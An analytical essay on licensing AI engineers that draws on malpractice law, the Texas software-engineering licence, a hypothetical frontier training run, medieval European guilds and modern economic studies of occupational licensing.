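Choi argues that a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient for courts to apply the malpractice rule, which judges practitioners by their profession's customary standard. He points out that courts first applied the rule to doctors when medicine had little prestige and its education and ethics were still unsettled. Sharma disagrees, saying that courts will refuse to apply the customary standard to an unlicensed field, and cites decisions that refused to apply it to computer specialists. Choi concedes that the latest Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, also defines professions by features such as licensing. Sharma is probably right about how most judges would rule now,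 but Choi is arguing that they should rule differently.

Choi had earlier concluded that software developers met his conditions. He finds AI a closer question. Programmers write each line of ordinary software for a purpose, whereas a learning algorithm sets a neural network's weights from data. The developer exercises judgement in a few choices, mainly the algorithm, the settings that govern learning and the data. Choi says that "folk wisdom" guides these choices more than science does, which is a reason for courts to defer to the profession. But because the choices are few, and errors are easier to measure than in ordinary software, experts may eventually agree on baseline standards, and a jury could then apply the ordinary test of reasonable care.

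Choi also doubted that AI was an essential service. In 1938 the first Restatement of Torts classed flying as ultrahazardous, so aircraft operators had to pay for crash damage even if they had been careful. Choi favours similar strict liability for AI until society depends on it. In early 2024, when he was writing, he thought AI was only beginning to enter common use, and this part of his argument looks weaker now. He also asks why anyone should trust an occupation to govern itself when many of its leaders say self-governance cannot work, and this doubt has held up better.

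Later the same year, in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) again urged policymakers to focus on the people who design, test and maintain AI systems rather than on the systems themselves. A review of his work in the online journal Jotwell notes that developers may face far greater liability if courts hold them to ordinary reasonable care instead of a professional standard.

Sharma thinks Choi is worried that the field is young and has no agreed standards. She replies that these are reasons to create a profession, because a licensing body would force engineers to agree on minimum standards. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work, and medicine still has standards.

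Her reply is convincing for simple rules. Nobody needs a theory of deep learning to require that engineers test the version of the model they are about to release. However, her reply doesn't address Choi's point that once experts agree on such rules, a court can enforce them without deferring to a profession. A board might also turn today's folk wisdom into law and punish engineers who found something better.

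### What happened when software engineers tried it

Since 1937, Texas had required anyone who used "engineer" as a professional title to hold a licence. By the 1990s many programmers called themselves software engineers. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers recognised software engineering as a field in which people could get a licence, and asked two professional societies, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society, for help with an examination.

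The board's representatives told an ACM panel that they wanted to license software engineers to assure public safety. *Not Now, Not Like This*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the panel agreed no test could assure it. Structural engineers can check a design against a building code, but the article says, "We do not have building codes for programs." Some panel members hoped that starting to license people would help the field mature, which is essentially Sharma's answer to Choi. The ACM's council decided that the possible harm of licensing outweighed any good.

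In May 1999 ACM's council announced that it opposed licensing as premature, and in June 2000 it left a joint committee with the IEEE Computer Society because it thought the committee had become too involved in promoting licences. ACM (2002) gave two main reasons for opposing licensing. Candidates for the Professional Engineer licence had to study subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which have little to do with software. The public would also take a licence as proof that its holder could produce reliable software, and the council thought nobody could promise that yet.

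Texas licensed software engineers anyway, and had 44 by May 2002, according to a member of the Texas board's advisory committee writing in Communications of the ACM. He thought the scheme had gone smoothly, largely because people with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, could skip the examinations. But *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, by two professors at the Houston university in the same publication, said that licensing had had "practically no effect" after four years and that none of their students had ever asked them about it.

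The committee member guessed that a national examination in software might take ten years or more. The Texas board and several engineering societies, including the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), developed one that was introduced in 2013. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) says the examination struggled to reach an audience. Only 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings, and 19 were registered for April 2018. NCEES, the national council that ran the examination, dropped it after the April 2019 sitting.

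The main cause was probably that most software engineers didn't need the licence. The Texas scheme covered consultants but not employees, even those who worked for companies making safety-critical systems. For employees, the licence was in effect a certificate, and the Rice professors' former students reported that it was almost invisible in the industry. The examinations also put people off. Collins, a member of an IEEE committee on licensing, explains that candidates had to pass a general engineering examination first, and many competent software engineers lacked the background for it.

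A frontier AI law that copied the exemption for employees would cover almost nobody, since nearly everyone who builds these models works for a company. But Congress could leave the exemption out, and people would then have to take the examination if they wanted the job. The Texas experience shows that few people bother with an optional licence, but it is little evidence of what a compulsory one would do. A new AI examination could also leave out thermodynamics, though its questions would quickly become outdated.

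The ACM's worry about ignorance applies more directly to AI. An examination can show that someone understands training methods and testing procedures, but not that they will recognise a dangerous model if the experts don't yet have a reliable way to do so. Officials might still relax their checks on a company because all its engineers had passed.

The Rice professors also objected that companies hiring software consultants can usually tell good ones from bad without a licence to guide them. Frontier companies can judge their own recruits too, probably better than a board could. The case for a personal licence is therefore stronger for misconduct that helps the employer and hurts everyone else, such as approving a release without finishing the tests.

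### Three rules applied to one training run

Suppose a company has 400 people working on a new frontier model:

| Work | People |
|---|---|
| Collecting and cleaning data | 60 |
| Designing and running the pretraining | 50 |
| Keeping the chips and their software working | 70 |
| Reinforcement learning and other later training | 110 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 50 |
| Protecting the weights | 40 |
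| Managing the project and approving the release | 20 |

A data engineer loosens a filter that removes papers on dangerous viruses, because it has also been deleting useful medical text. The test team finds the model safe, but the team tested a version from before the last round of reinforcement learning. An executive then brings the launch forward by two weeks to beat a competitor, which leaves no time to repeat the test. After the launch, the model gives a user real help in growing a dangerous virus. The engineer, the test team and the executive each had a defensible reason, and none of them knew what the others had done.

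If every engineer needs a licence, the result depends on who counts as an engineer. A licence limited to people who train the model would cover the 160 in pretraining and later training, but none of the three people who contributed to the failure. Adding the data and test teams would raise the number to 270 and include two of the three, but not the executive who moved the launch. The board might also struggle to punish engineers, because each could say that colleagues elsewhere do the same.

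A broad licence would help most if someone noticed the problem in time. A tester who realised the results were out of date could refuse to approve them, and no licensed colleague could lawfully approve them instead. The company would have to put 270 people through licensing to get this protection. If approval took three months, it would also have to wait that long for each unlicensed newcomer.

**If one responsible engineer signs**, the company needs only one licensed person, who must approve the whole model before release. Sharma suggests something like this as a rule within a licensed profession, with the signer answerable for everything from the data to the safety tests. The rule could also work without a licensed profession, with the other 399 people unlicensed.

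She takes the idea from the Hyatt Regency disaster of 1981, when walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. An engineer had approved a dangerous design change over the phone and argued that someone else was responsible for that part. The American Society of Civil Engineers' conduct committee held that the engineer whose seal is on the final design is responsible for all of it.

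In the imagined run, the signer would have a strong reason to ask which version the team had tested, and would probably find the mistake. The changed filter would be harder to catch. One person can't check the work of 400 people, and models have no equivalent of a building code to check that work against. In practice, the signature would confirm that the team had followed the required steps but not that the model was safe.

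The company would also choose the signer, so it might choose someone easy to persuade. To discourage this, the regulator could require the company to report and explain any change of signer. Even then, good engineers might refuse a job that made them responsible for the mistakes of hundreds of other people.

**If only senior managers need approval**, the rule covers the executive who moved the launch. Britain has regulated banks this way since March 2016 under its Senior Managers Regime. A bank needs a regulator's approval before it appoints someone to certain top posts, and each post has a written statement of its holder's responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish that manager if they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The bank itself must check every year that less senior staff who could cause serious harm are fit for their jobs.

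The case of TSB, a British bank, shows how this can apply to technology. In 2018 it moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out of their accounts. In 2023 a regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure a supplier was ready for the move. Fines like this have been rare.

For the imagined company, five to ten approvals might be enough. If one executive was responsible for safety testing and another for the launch date, neither could easily claim that the retest was someone else's job. But a manager may not understand the technical work. Someone could tell the executive that the model had passed when only the earlier version had, and the executive might not know to ask about the later one.

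A signer and a few approved managers would together cover both the stale test and the hurried launch, and would need about ten approvals rather than 270. Licensing every engineer would also let ordinary engineers refuse, which could matter a great deal if the signer and the managers all wanted to launch. Congress could provide part of that protection by making it illegal to punish an engineer who refuses to break a written safety rule. The company could still look for someone more willing, but the signer would have to explain why an engineer had refused.

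### When an AI system does the research

All three rules assume that people do most of the work. In June 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic because its Claude models were writing code faster than people could check it. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

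The September figure needs some caution because it comes from Anthropic's account of its own work, and the company said it had used its own models to make the ratings. People also still supervised Claude on the work it "led". Even so, a rule that reserves certain tasks for licensed people would have less effect if software did a growing share of those tasks.

If an AI agent had loosened the data filter in the imagined run, a board could not punish it, because an agent has no career to lose. Medicine has a similar problem with unlicensed assistants who work under doctors. Sharma notes that malpractice law already divides responsibility within teams that include people outside the profession. The licensed engineer who gave the agent its task or approved the change could be responsible in the same way.

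A personal licence would then cover directing and reviewing the work more than doing it, and the definition of licensed work would have to say so clearly. If it covered only writing training code, an unlicensed person could legally ask an AI agent to write the code.

The harder problem is how much work one person can review. The Decoder describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which people still decide the direction of research but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000. Each person would then be responsible for the work of 100. That is 4,000 hours of work in a 40-hour week, so a person who did nothing but review would have 36 seconds for each hour of work.

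Nobody can review a research project properly at that speed, so the licensed person would have to check only a sample or use another AI system to check the work. A standard could require a person to read every change to the data filters, the safety tests and the controls on the weights, and allow spot checks on the rest. This would slow the company down, and its managers would be under pressure to weaken the rule. A reviewer who could lose their licence might resist that pressure better than an unlicensed one.

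Anthropic also describes a future in which AI systems do all the work of improving themselves. There might then be no engineers doing work that requires a personal licence. The only people left to license would be those who start the system and can shut it down, who in most companies are the senior managers.

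## How guilds controlled entry, training and knowledge

Sharma's licensing body would decide who may work as an AI engineer, but not who may learn the work. Europe's craft guilds decided both. From the thirteenth century, anyone who wanted to practise a trade in most European towns needed a licence from its guild. This lasted for the next 300 to 600 years, depending on the place, according to the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie in *The Economics of Guilds* (2014). The licence covered both the person and the business, because a master craftsman usually owned his workshop.

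### One weaver's route to mastership

Martin is a fictional 15-year-old in a German town in the 1650s. He is a shoemaker's son who wants to become a master weaver of worsted, a light woollen cloth. The rules he faces come from several real guilds, since no two guilds had quite the same rules.

A weavers' guild held a charter from the town or the prince. Only its masters could weave and sell certain cloths in the district, buy the yarn, employ the spinners and use the looms. In return, guilds gave rulers fees and loans and helped them collect taxes. The courts punished outsiders who ignored a guild's monopoly, and sometimes their customers too. In 1662 a Bohemian court fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild.

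Martin meets the guild's requirements for an apprenticeship because his parents were married, they belong to the town's church, and nobody in the family has followed a "defiling" occupation. His sister would be refused because she is female. A German jurist explained in 1780 that guilds accepted only males as apprentices, however well a woman might know the work. Most guilds also shut out Jews, migrants and former serfs. A master's widow could often keep his workshop going, but with fewer rights than a man.

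Martin then needs a master with an open place. Many guilds limited the number of apprentices in each workshop, often to one or two. This kept masters from filling their shops with cheap labour and slowed the supply of future competitors. Martin's father signs a contract and pays a fee. For the next three to five years (at least seven in England), Martin lives in the master's house and works for little or no pay.

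He next becomes a journeyman, a trained worker who may earn wages but may not take customers of his own. The guild caps his wages and, like many German guilds, makes him spend several years travelling from town to town for work. Journeymen couldn't always quit freely. In 1781 a pinmakers' guild in Normandy fined a journeyman five years' wages for quitting against its rules.

When Martin comes home, he makes a masterpiece, a sample of work that the guild's masters judge. They have a reason to be strict, since he will compete with them. He must also become a citizen of the town and pay the guild's entry fee. Fees varied widely, but the grocers' guild in sixteenth-century Paris charged a journeyman about nine years' wages. Some guilds also limited the number of masters. Paris allowed 72 master clockmakers in the seventeenth century, so a qualified man might have to wait for a master to die.

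The guild keeps watching Martin after he becomes a master. Its inspectors check his cloth and can withhold the seal he needs to sell it. In 1661 one German guild refused to seal the weaver Jacob Zeyher's cloth because it was terrible and cheap. Zeyher replied that his customers in Offenburg wanted it that way. Eight years later a court fined another weaver a maidservant's yearly wage for letting a female servant weave.

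The son of Martin's master may have a much easier time. A merchant in Thuringia complained in 1681 that masters' sons hardly ever travelled and didn't have to make a masterpiece, and so "did not know how to do anything". Over half the masters admitted to the Rouen ribbon-makers' guild were masters' sons who had served no apprenticeship, and another third had bought special "privileges". Fewer than a tenth had come through the guild's own apprenticeship.

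### Epstein's case for guilds

S. R. Epstein's *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* (1998) argued that the main purpose of guilds was to make training possible, although on the evidence so far they look like a way to keep people out. Epstein thought guilds took monopoly profits when they could, but that these profits don't explain why guilds arose or lasted so long.

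His argument starts from a problem facing any employer of trainees. Suppose that in each of the first two years, Martin's food, spoiled yarn and teaching time cost his master 10 coins more than his work is worth. In each of the next three years, he earns the master 8 coins more than he costs. Over five years the master gains 4 coins. But if Martin leaves after the third year to earn a wage from a rival who paid nothing for his training, the master loses 12. A master who expects this won't teach him. Martin, in turn, worries that the master will use him as a servant and teach him nothing.

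A guild could deal with both problems because nobody could work openly as a master outside it. It could boycott a runaway apprentice, punish a master who poached one, and find an apprentice a new master if the first one died. Epstein interpreted other rules in the same way, arguing that the long term of apprenticeship gave the master time to recover his costs and that the entry fee was a kind of deposit against bad behaviour.

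Epstein thought these arrangements spread skill as a side effect. Masters had to work near one another to watch for cheating, so they also saw each other's methods. Journeymen carried techniques between towns. Of the more than 4,000 master artisans in Vienna in 1742, fewer than a quarter had been born there.

He also cited an estimate that labour productivity in fine woollen cloth rose by about 240 percent under guild control between the late thirteenth century and the seventeenth. That is only about a third of one percent a year, and we can't infer from it what weavers would have achieved without guilds. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that guilds stopped all progress.

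Many craftsmen also worked outside the guilds. Only 32 percent of Vienna's master artisans belonged to one in 1736, which Epstein took as a sign that guild monopolies were weak. But this is a problem for his own theory, because guilds that couldn't stop two-thirds of the city's masters from working outside them would have struggled to stop those masters from hiring runaway apprentices.

### Ogilvie's case against them

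Ogilvie thinks guilds mainly served their members, at the expense of customers and everyone they shut out. She reaches the same conclusion in her 2019 book, *The European Guilds*, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Medieval Guilds* (2019).

She argues that guild privileges must have had an effect, because people paid so much to defend them or get around them. One German weavers' guild spent the equivalent of 115 days of a master's earnings every year between 1598 and 1760 on lobbying and disputes with outsiders. In 1706, illegal wigmakers in Paris were bribing guild officials with one or two years' worth of a journeyman's wages to let them work. She responds to the evidence of evasion by arguing that a guild could still push outsiders into a black market, where working was riskier and cost more.

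She also doubts that training explains why guilds existed. Merchants' and retailers' guilds seldom regulated it, although their members needed arithmetic, geography and foreign languages. Epstein's theory covers only manufacturing guilds, so this doesn't refute it. Craft guilds often did regulate training, at least on paper, but where they existed is harder for his theory to explain. Linen weaving, scythe making and lace making had guilds in many parts of Germany, Austria and Italy but none in many parts of England, Switzerland and the Low Countries, although the work needed much the same skills. In many crafts, families and masters made private training contracts, which they could enforce like any others.

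Guilds also certified people they had not trained, as in Rouen. They fought hardest against outsiders who could already do the work. If women and Jews without guild training had made obviously bad goods, customers would not have bought them.

The two historians also disagree about how guilds affected new techniques, and both cite the ribbon loom, which wove several ribbons at once. Ogilvie points out that most European governments protected guilds by blocking imports of cheap ribbons made on the loom. Epstein notes that Danzig suppressed the loom in about 1579, but an inventor patented it in Holland in 1604 and it had reached London by about 1614. A guild could keep a technique out of its own town for decades, but it had much less power to stop it elsewhere.

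Ogilvie has the stronger evidence about guilds' motives. Guilds sold mastership to untrained people, which they would have had little reason to do if they existed mainly to protect training. Epstein could still be right that guild apprenticeship spread skills, whatever the masters intended, and he himself thought many of the benefits were accidental.

### The apprentices who left early

Epstein's argument depends on apprentices serving most of their term. Patrick Wallis tested this in *Apprenticeship and Training in Premodern England* (2007) by matching London guild registers to a 1695 tax survey that listed the people in each household. Of 166 apprentices who should have been living with their masters, he found 98. Among those in their seventh year, only 5 of 13 were still there.

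Some of the missing apprentices had not run away. The survey may have overlooked them, or they may have been working elsewhere for the same master. Wallis estimates that about a fifth had moved to another master. He therefore treats the number of absences as an upper limit on how many had left.

A larger study, *Rules and Reality* (Minns and Wallis, 2009), found a similar pattern. It matched 1,091 apprentices in London and 2,230 in Bristol to their masters. In London, the share of apprentices living with their masters peaked at around 70 percent during the first two years and fell below 40 percent in the fourth. Many apprentices arrived months after signing the contract, and some left for a while and came back near the end. Overall, about half of the contracts ended early.

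Leaving an apprenticeship early could be a sensible choice. Benjamin Bangs, a shoemaker's apprentice in London, left after three years because he "understood [his] business pretty well". He mainly gave up the freedom of the city, the status that allowed a man to run his own business there, but he could still work for wages or set up in the countryside.

Printers' apprentices had fewer places to work than other apprentices, because the law restricted printing to London, Oxford and Cambridge. About 60 percent of apprentices in the London stationers' company, which covered printing, took up the freedom of the city, compared with 45 percent of all London apprentices. A junior engineer at a frontier AI company is in a similar position, since very few other employers do the same work.

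Wallis argues that masters kept taking apprentices because the cost of training was not concentrated at the start. London apprentices began at about 17 and could carry, clean and mind the shop from the first day. They learned mostly by watching and practising, which took little of the master's time. In 1589 officials set the pay for a London tiler's apprentice at 11 pence a day, which went to his master, when a basic diet cost about 2.6 pence. A master in that position would have lost little if the apprentice left. If Epstein's account of costs were right, masters would have lost money on many apprentices and stopped taking them.

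This is a serious problem for Epstein, because it suggests that apprenticeship could survive without the strict enforcement he thought it needed. But the evidence comes from two English cities in one decade. Wallis says the London guilds had not seriously weakened by the 1690s, while Ogilvie thinks they had lost much of their control by 1600. If she is right, the records show what happened under weak guilds and are weaker evidence about a German town with a strict guild.

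The findings also weaken Adam Smith's old complaint that England's seven-year apprenticeship was a device for keeping people out of trades that took far less time to learn. Many apprentices learned a trade in three or four years and left. The full term still mattered to anyone who wanted to open a shop in the city, so it restricted who could own a business more than who could learn the skill.

### Learning from people outside the family

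Ogilvie compares guilds with European trades that had none. In *Clans, Guilds, and Markets* (2018), the economists David de la Croix, Matthias Doepke and Joel Mokyr compare guilds with places where people learned only from relatives. Their mathematical model explains why Western Europe may have pulled ahead of other regions in technology before the Industrial Revolution.

In the model, nobody can learn a craft from a book. Craftsmen use different techniques, some better than others. An apprentice who learns from several masters keeps the best technique he has seen, and sometimes adds an idea of his own. Knowledge therefore grows faster when apprentices learn from masters whose techniques differ.

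In the model, each craftsman's inefficiency is drawn at random from an exponential distribution, so low values are common and very high ones rare. The lowest of *m* independent draws is, on average, 1/*m* of the average single draw. An apprentice who learned from four unrelated masters would therefore have, on average, a quarter of the inefficiency of a boy who learned only from his father.

Four uncles would help much less. If the same grandfather taught them all, they have much the same technique, and the boy gains only from what each has discovered since. A clan does better than a single family because it shares these discoveries among more people, but it rarely brings in techniques from outside.

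A stranger who takes on an apprentice may not bother to teach him. A father has a reason to teach because he cares about his son's future, and a clan can press an uncle to teach. In the model, guilds solve this problem because masters supervise one another, as Epstein described. But the masters also limit the number of apprenticeships to keep the price up. Guilds therefore spread knowledge faster than clans but more slowly than an open market in which courts enforce the contracts.

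The model also helps explain why guilds took hold in Europe. Most Western Europeans lived in small families, so they had a lot to gain from an institution that let their sons learn from strangers. In a society with strong clans, such as China, people already had some of that benefit, so they had less reason to set up a new institution.

These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions and can't show how well real guild masters taught. Some historical evidence fits the model. Minns and Wallis report that English apprentices often travelled a long way to work for masters who were not relatives, in trades quite different from their fathers'. Rouen's ribbon-makers fit it badly because their guild took most of its masters from members' families, which made it close to a clan.

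The model can be reconciled with Ogilvie, because a guild could spread knowledge better than a clan and still do worse than a trade that anyone could enter under an ordinary contract. The comparison with clans matters less for frontier AI, because companies already hire engineers who have no family ties to them.

### Venetian glass

A guild that trained people well also gave them secrets they could take elsewhere. Venice faced this problem with its glassmakers, who for centuries made the finest glass and mirrors in Europe. In 1291 the government moved the city's glass furnaces to the nearby island of Murano, mainly because of the danger of fire. The move also put the craftsmen in one small place, where they were easier to watch.

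From the late thirteenth century, Venice tried to stop glassmakers from working abroad. A man who left could lose his right to work on Murano and face a fine or prison if he came back. A harsher rule, repeated in a popular story, appears in a set of secret statutes published in 1819 that historians generally consider a forgery. Under that rule, the state would imprison a runaway's relatives and, if he still refused to return, send someone to kill him.

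In practice the Venetian government often had to coax people home. When plague struck in 1630 and 1631, forty glassmakers fled, and Venice issued a decree to recall them. Epstein thought that weak administrations and competition between states made emigration bans hard to enforce anywhere. The only reliable way to keep a craftsman was to make staying more attractive than leaving. In the 1630s a Murano glassmaker moved to England for five to ten times what he earned in Venice.

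Glassmakers also kept secrets from each other. They wrote their methods in private recipe books, several hundred of which survive. One employee stole his master's recipes and sold them to a rival, then married the rival's daughter and used the money to open his own furnace. A ban on emigration didn't prevent this kind of theft, because no one had to leave Venice to commit it.

Other countries got the knowledge from emigrants and books. In 1575 Elizabeth I gave Jacopo Verzelini, a Venetian in London, a 21-year monopoly on Venetian-style glass on condition that he teach the craft to her subjects. Antonio Neri, a Florentine priest, published a book of glass recipes in 1612, and an English translation appeared in 1662.

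Yet Louis XIV's minister Jean-Baptiste Colbert recruited mirror-makers from Murano in the 1660s. Recipes alone were evidently not enough, because much of the skill lay in judging the heat of the glass and handling it, which a beginner had to learn from someone who could do it.

Colbert's recruits guarded their methods from the French workers. Venetian diplomats used threats and pardons to get the recruits back, and most had gone home by 1667, after about two years in France. Two had died in Paris that year, which started rumours of poisoning that nobody proved.

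Forbidding craftsmen to leave didn't save Venice's lead. By the end of the century the French had invented a better method, casting large sheets of glass by pouring it onto a table, which made much bigger mirrors than Murano's glassblowing. Ogilvie notes that the Venetian government ended up blocking imports of French mirrors to protect the Murano guild.

The secrecy probably delayed competitors, since they had to pay so much for a few people. It worked best while only a small group on one island had the knowledge, and even then it depended on keeping those people content.

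### Places without guilds, and the end of guilds

The clearest effect of removing a guild was that more people entered the trade. When some Dutch towns made their guilds lower the barriers to entry in the 1750s, many poorer people joined, especially women. After France abolished its guilds in 1791, tens of thousands of men and women applied to practise trades that guilds had controlled. This is strong evidence that guilds had kept out people who wanted to work in those trades, but it doesn't show how well the newcomers worked.

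Output also grew in some places where guilds had little or no control. In the 1760s the woollen weavers' guilds of Brno, in what is now the Czech Republic, lost their power over entry and technology, and Ogilvie reports that the industry immediately began to grow quickly. By 1782, 85 percent of cotton manufacturing in Normandy was in small areas exempt from guild rules. In England, the machines of the Industrial Revolution appeared in towns without guilds, such as Manchester and Birmingham, rather than in the old guild towns.

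These comparisons don't isolate the effect of guilds, because Manchester and Birmingham had other advantages, including nearby coal, and rulers who weakened the guilds often changed other things at the same time. Acemoglu, Cantoni and colleagues found in *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011) that the parts of Germany where Napoleonic France had imposed its reforms later urbanised faster. But France had also abolished feudal duties and brought in a new legal code there, so nobody can say how much of the growth came from ending the guilds.

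In the eighteenth century, London made the most advanced precision instruments in Europe. Ogilvie attributes this partly to open entry: the city's clockmakers' and spectacle-makers' companies no longer controlled who could join the trade, so people came in from neighbouring trades with new methods. In France, guild rules fixed the size of workshops and which craft could do which task, and the industry struggled. Making these instruments took great skill, so the comparison is evidence against the idea that difficult work needs a closed guild.

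Epstein replied by pointing out that the Dutch formed most of their guilds during the boom years between 1610 and 1670, when their shipbuilders were among the most inventive in Europe. He also pointed out that innovation fell sharply after 1600, when much of that shipbuilding moved from the towns to the countryside. Ogilvie's Dutch example is Leiden, which limited or banned its textile guilds and introduced hundreds of new fabrics between 1580 and 1797. Dutch industry evidently did well both with and without guilds, so the Dutch evidence doesn't settle the dispute.

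His other answer was that guilds never lost to a better system. Governments abolished them by law, in France in 1791, England in 1835 and Germany in 1869, largely because they wanted no rival authority over their citizens. This explains why guilds ended, but it is a weak defence of what they did, because a guild with a legal monopoly could survive for centuries without being efficient.

Epstein also says that unions, professional associations and public bodies took over the guilds' role in training. Skilled trades still needed a way to train beginners, but most of the new organisations could train them without deciding who was allowed to sell cloth.

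## What modern occupational licensing does to quality, prices and entry

After the guilds had gone, American governments at first left most occupations open. Wright's *Occupational Liberty and Licensing before the US Civil War* surveyed 15,000 statutes from the period and found that only doctors, lawyers and ship pilots needed a licence in the modern sense. By the early 1950s about 5 percent of American workers needed one, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Occupational Licensing*. Recent surveys put the share between 20 and 30 percent.

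Licensing requirements vary a lot. A truck driver has to pass a medical examination, a knowledge test and a road test, while an electrician spends several years in classes and an apprenticeship. States write most of the rules and often differ on which jobs need a licence, so economists have been able to compare the same job with and without one.

### Why a licence might help customers

In his 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, George Akerlof explained how good sellers can leave a market when customers can't tell them from bad ones. Suppose a town has equal numbers of careful and careless bookkeepers. An hour of careful work is worth $100 to a client, and a careful bookkeeper will change jobs if she earns less than $80 an hour. An hour of careless work is worth $40, and a careless bookkeeper will do it for $30.

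Clients can't tell careful bookkeepers from careless ones, so they will pay at most the average value, $70. At that price, the careful bookkeepers leave. Clients then realise that only careless ones remain and won't pay more than $40. Many clients would have paid $90 for careful work, but no bookkeeper could prove that hers was careful.

In 1979 Hayne Leland showed that a minimum standard can help in a market like this. If a test keeps careless bookkeepers out, clients will pay up to $100 an hour and careful bookkeepers will return. But preparing for the test raises the rate a careful bookkeeper needs. If it adds $15 an hour, she will work for $95 and the market survives, but if it adds $25, she needs $105, which no client will pay. Leland also warned that a profession allowed to choose its own standard is more likely to set it too high than too low.

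In Carl Shapiro's 1986 model, clients differ in how much they value quality. A small shop with ten invoices a month may be content with a $40 bookkeeper. If the law requires every bookkeeper to train, some will have more training than their clients want to pay for. Clients who care a lot about quality benefit, while the others face higher prices.

Milton Friedman argued for certification over licensing in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). Careful bookkeepers could take the test a licence would require and advertise that they had passed, but a shop could still hire someone who hadn't. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a think tank, likewise recommends that states consider replacing licences with voluntary certificates. In the bookkeeping example, certification works at least as well as a licence because a client who ignores the certificate bears the loss.

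### What an extra year of instruction costs

For many entrants, the main burden of a licence is the time it takes to get. Suppose someone could start work today at $50,000 a year, but a new rule makes her spend a year in unpaid instruction first. Every year's pay then arrives a year late. At 8 percent interest, $54,000 in a year's time is worth the same as $50,000 now, so she needs about 8 percent higher pay for the rest of her career to be no worse off.

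The exact figure is slightly higher if she retires at the same age as before, about 8.4 percent over a 40-year career, because she also loses a year of work. Course fees would add to it. Two unpaid years would require about 17 percent, and the seven years of an English apprenticeship about 71 percent, although a master fed and housed his apprentice.

If pay doesn't rise enough, some people choose another job. The resulting shortage pushes pay up, and customers pay part of the increase through higher prices. This happens even if the licensing body is honest and accepts everyone who passes.

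### Pay and the number of workers

In a national survey published in 2013, Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger found that 29 percent of workers had to hold a licence, and that licensed workers earned about 18 percent more than similar workers without one. The premium for a government certificate, which leaves the job open to people without one, was much smaller. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) reports that Kleiner and Krueger's estimates of the licensing premium, including those from their earlier work, range from 11 to 18 percent.

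Comparing individuals with and without licences can't show that the licence caused the higher pay. People who get licences tend to be older and better educated, and they may also be more ambitious, which is hard to measure in a survey.

Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, avoided part of this problem by comparing people near state borders where one state licensed an occupation and its neighbour did not. Workers a few miles apart should be fairly similar. They found that licensing reduced an occupation's labour supply by an average of 17 to 27 percent. In the working paper, they reported that the reduction was largest for white workers and smaller for black workers.

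One weakness of a border comparison is that people who live near the border may take jobs on the other side. This lowers the number of workers in one state and raises it in the other, so the effect of the licence looks larger than it would be if both states had the same law.

The most complete accounting comes from Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*. They used a government survey of 624,723 workers from 2015 to 2018 and measured the share of people in each occupation and state who had a licence. In simplified form, their equation was:

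outcome = occupation effect + state effect + β × share licensed

The occupation effect accounts for electricians earning more than cashiers everywhere, and the state effect accounts for some states paying more in general. The remaining comparison is, for example, whether dental assistants earn more in Minnesota, which licenses them, than in Wisconsin, which doesn't, after adjusting for how those two states pay everyone else. β is the effect of going from no workers being licensed to all of them being licensed.

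Moving to full licensing raised wages by 15 percent and weekly hours by 3 percent, but cut the number of workers by 29 percent. That drop suggests that workers were worse off overall, since people would not have avoided the job if the higher pay had fully made up for what it took to enter.

Kleiner and Soltas estimate that the average licence takes an entrant about 1.4 years. They put the cost of each year of licence training at nearly 20 percent of pay, and of the whole requirement at about 26 percent. A 15 percent rise in pay covers a little under 60 percent of that. The 8 percent rule would put the cost at only about 11 percent of pay, but it doesn't account for workers who move. A licence is often worthless in another state and always worthless in another occupation, and about 11 percent of licensed workers switch one or the other every year.

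Customers seemed to value the extra training, but their willingness to pay more for licensed workers offset only about 80 percent of the rise in price. Overall, licensing reduced the value that workers and customers got from the occupation by about 12 percent, and workers bore 70 percent of that loss. These figures are uncertain. Within the margin of error, the total loss ranges from about 1 to 22 percent, and the customers' share could be zero.

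The result also applies only to jobs that some states license and others don't, so the main estimates exclude doctors, lawyers and other occupations that every state licenses. When Kleiner and Soltas extrapolated the pattern to those occupations, they estimated that a licence raises what customers are willing to pay by about 50 percent, enough to make licensing worthwhile. No state leaves these jobs unlicensed, so the estimate can't be checked by comparing states, but it suggests that states have tended to license the jobs where customers gain most.

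### Home repairs

A customer's willingness to pay is an indirect measure of quality. *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied quality more directly, using a website where people hire painters, electricians, interior designers and other home professionals. A customer describes the job, several professionals send quotes, and the customer can see their prices and reviews.

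The data covered more than a million requests. Professionals could upload proof of a licence, and the site displayed a badge after checking it, which typically took six days. The length of the delay was unrelated to who the professional was, so Farronato and colleagues could compare hiring just before and just after the badge appeared. They found no significant change, but a professional's first review immediately raised their chance of being hired.

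They also surveyed people across the country who had recently bought home services. Fewer than 1 percent listed the licence among their top three reasons for choosing someone. Only 61 percent were sure the person they hired was licensed, and most of those had found out when they signed the contract.

Customers may ignore a license badge and still benefit from the licensing law if it keeps bad electricians out of the market. To test this, Farronato and colleagues ranked each state's licensing rules for each occupation by strictness. Where rules were stricter, fewer professionals sent quotes and prices were higher, but customers didn't give better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again.

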